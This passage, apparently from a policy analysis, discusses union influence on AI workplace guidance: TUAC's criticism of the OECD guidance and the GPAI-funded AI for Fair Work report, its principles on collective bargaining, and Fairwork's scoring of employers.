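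Nilsson responded on the day of publication, in TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. She objected that the guidance does not address the risks of AI at work. It tells companies to inform and consult the people affected but does not ask companies to let them monitor risks or share in decisions, and it leaves out collective bargaining. TUAC asked the OECD to set out the steps it expects from companies and to promote labour rights at every stage of developing and using AI. OECD Watch was also disappointed by the omission of risks but still found the guidance useful.

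In this case unions had early access, allies and clear demands, and still lost on the point that mattered most to them. The text might have been worse without their efforts, but the outcome makes it hard to argue that participation alone is enough.

### AI for Fair Work

Unions got much more of what they wanted from AI for Fair Work, a GPAI project on ethical principles for AI in the workplace. Researchers at Fairwork, which rates working conditions and is based partly at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote the 2022 report with GPAI funding. Four of the ten advisory group members held union posts, the same four as in the working group.

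Cant and colleagues began with a literature review, which eventually covered 311 items, and discussed a first draft with the working group. They then interviewed 21 people, including eight who represented unions or workers and five from the private sector. They deliberately included many from the labour side because earlier debates had neglected workers. After a focus group with four participants, they circulated a new draft in a survey that asked people to rank the principles and comment on them, and received 117 responses.

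Under the final report's ten principles, employers should explain how AI affects people's jobs, collect only the data they need and test systems properly before using them. They should also explore ways to share ownership of data, including collective data rights for unions. Some uses, such as certain kinds of invasive surveillance, should be off limits however large the benefits.

The tenth principle is collective worker voice. Employers should negotiate with the union, if there is one, whenever they introduce or substantially change an AI system. Employers without a union should consult staff anonymously at least once a year and take the results seriously. The researchers chose bargaining because general principles don't settle what to do when employers and staff have conflicting interests over a particular system.

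Some of this resembles Colclough's programme, but she is not among the report's authors, advisers or reviewers. Her only documented connection is her seat on the Steering Committee, which guided the working group before it chose the project in 2021.

It is also hard to know how much the union advisers contributed. The researchers had set out to correct the neglect of workers, so they might have reached similar conclusions without them. They also had more freedom than the drafters of the OECD's texts, because the report expresses the experts' personal opinions and no government had to endorse it. This probably helps explain why collective bargaining is in the report but not in the OECD Principles.

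The project continued after the report, and in 2023, after two workplace studies, the researchers cut the ten principles to five. Fairwork (2023) describes that version as building on GPAI's, and Fairwork's *AI Principles* (2025) replaced it in November 2025. Fairwork uses the principles to assess employers of people who work on developing and deploying AI. To earn the first point, an employer must pay at least the local minimum wage or the collectively agreed wage, whichever is higher.

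Fairwork had already tried this method on digital labour platforms. By late 2022, Cant and colleagues had counted 33 platforms that had together made more than a hundred changes in workers' favour. So principles can improve conditions without becoming law, if somebody checks companies against them and publishes the scores. But this works best on companies that care about their reputation, since others can ignore their scores.
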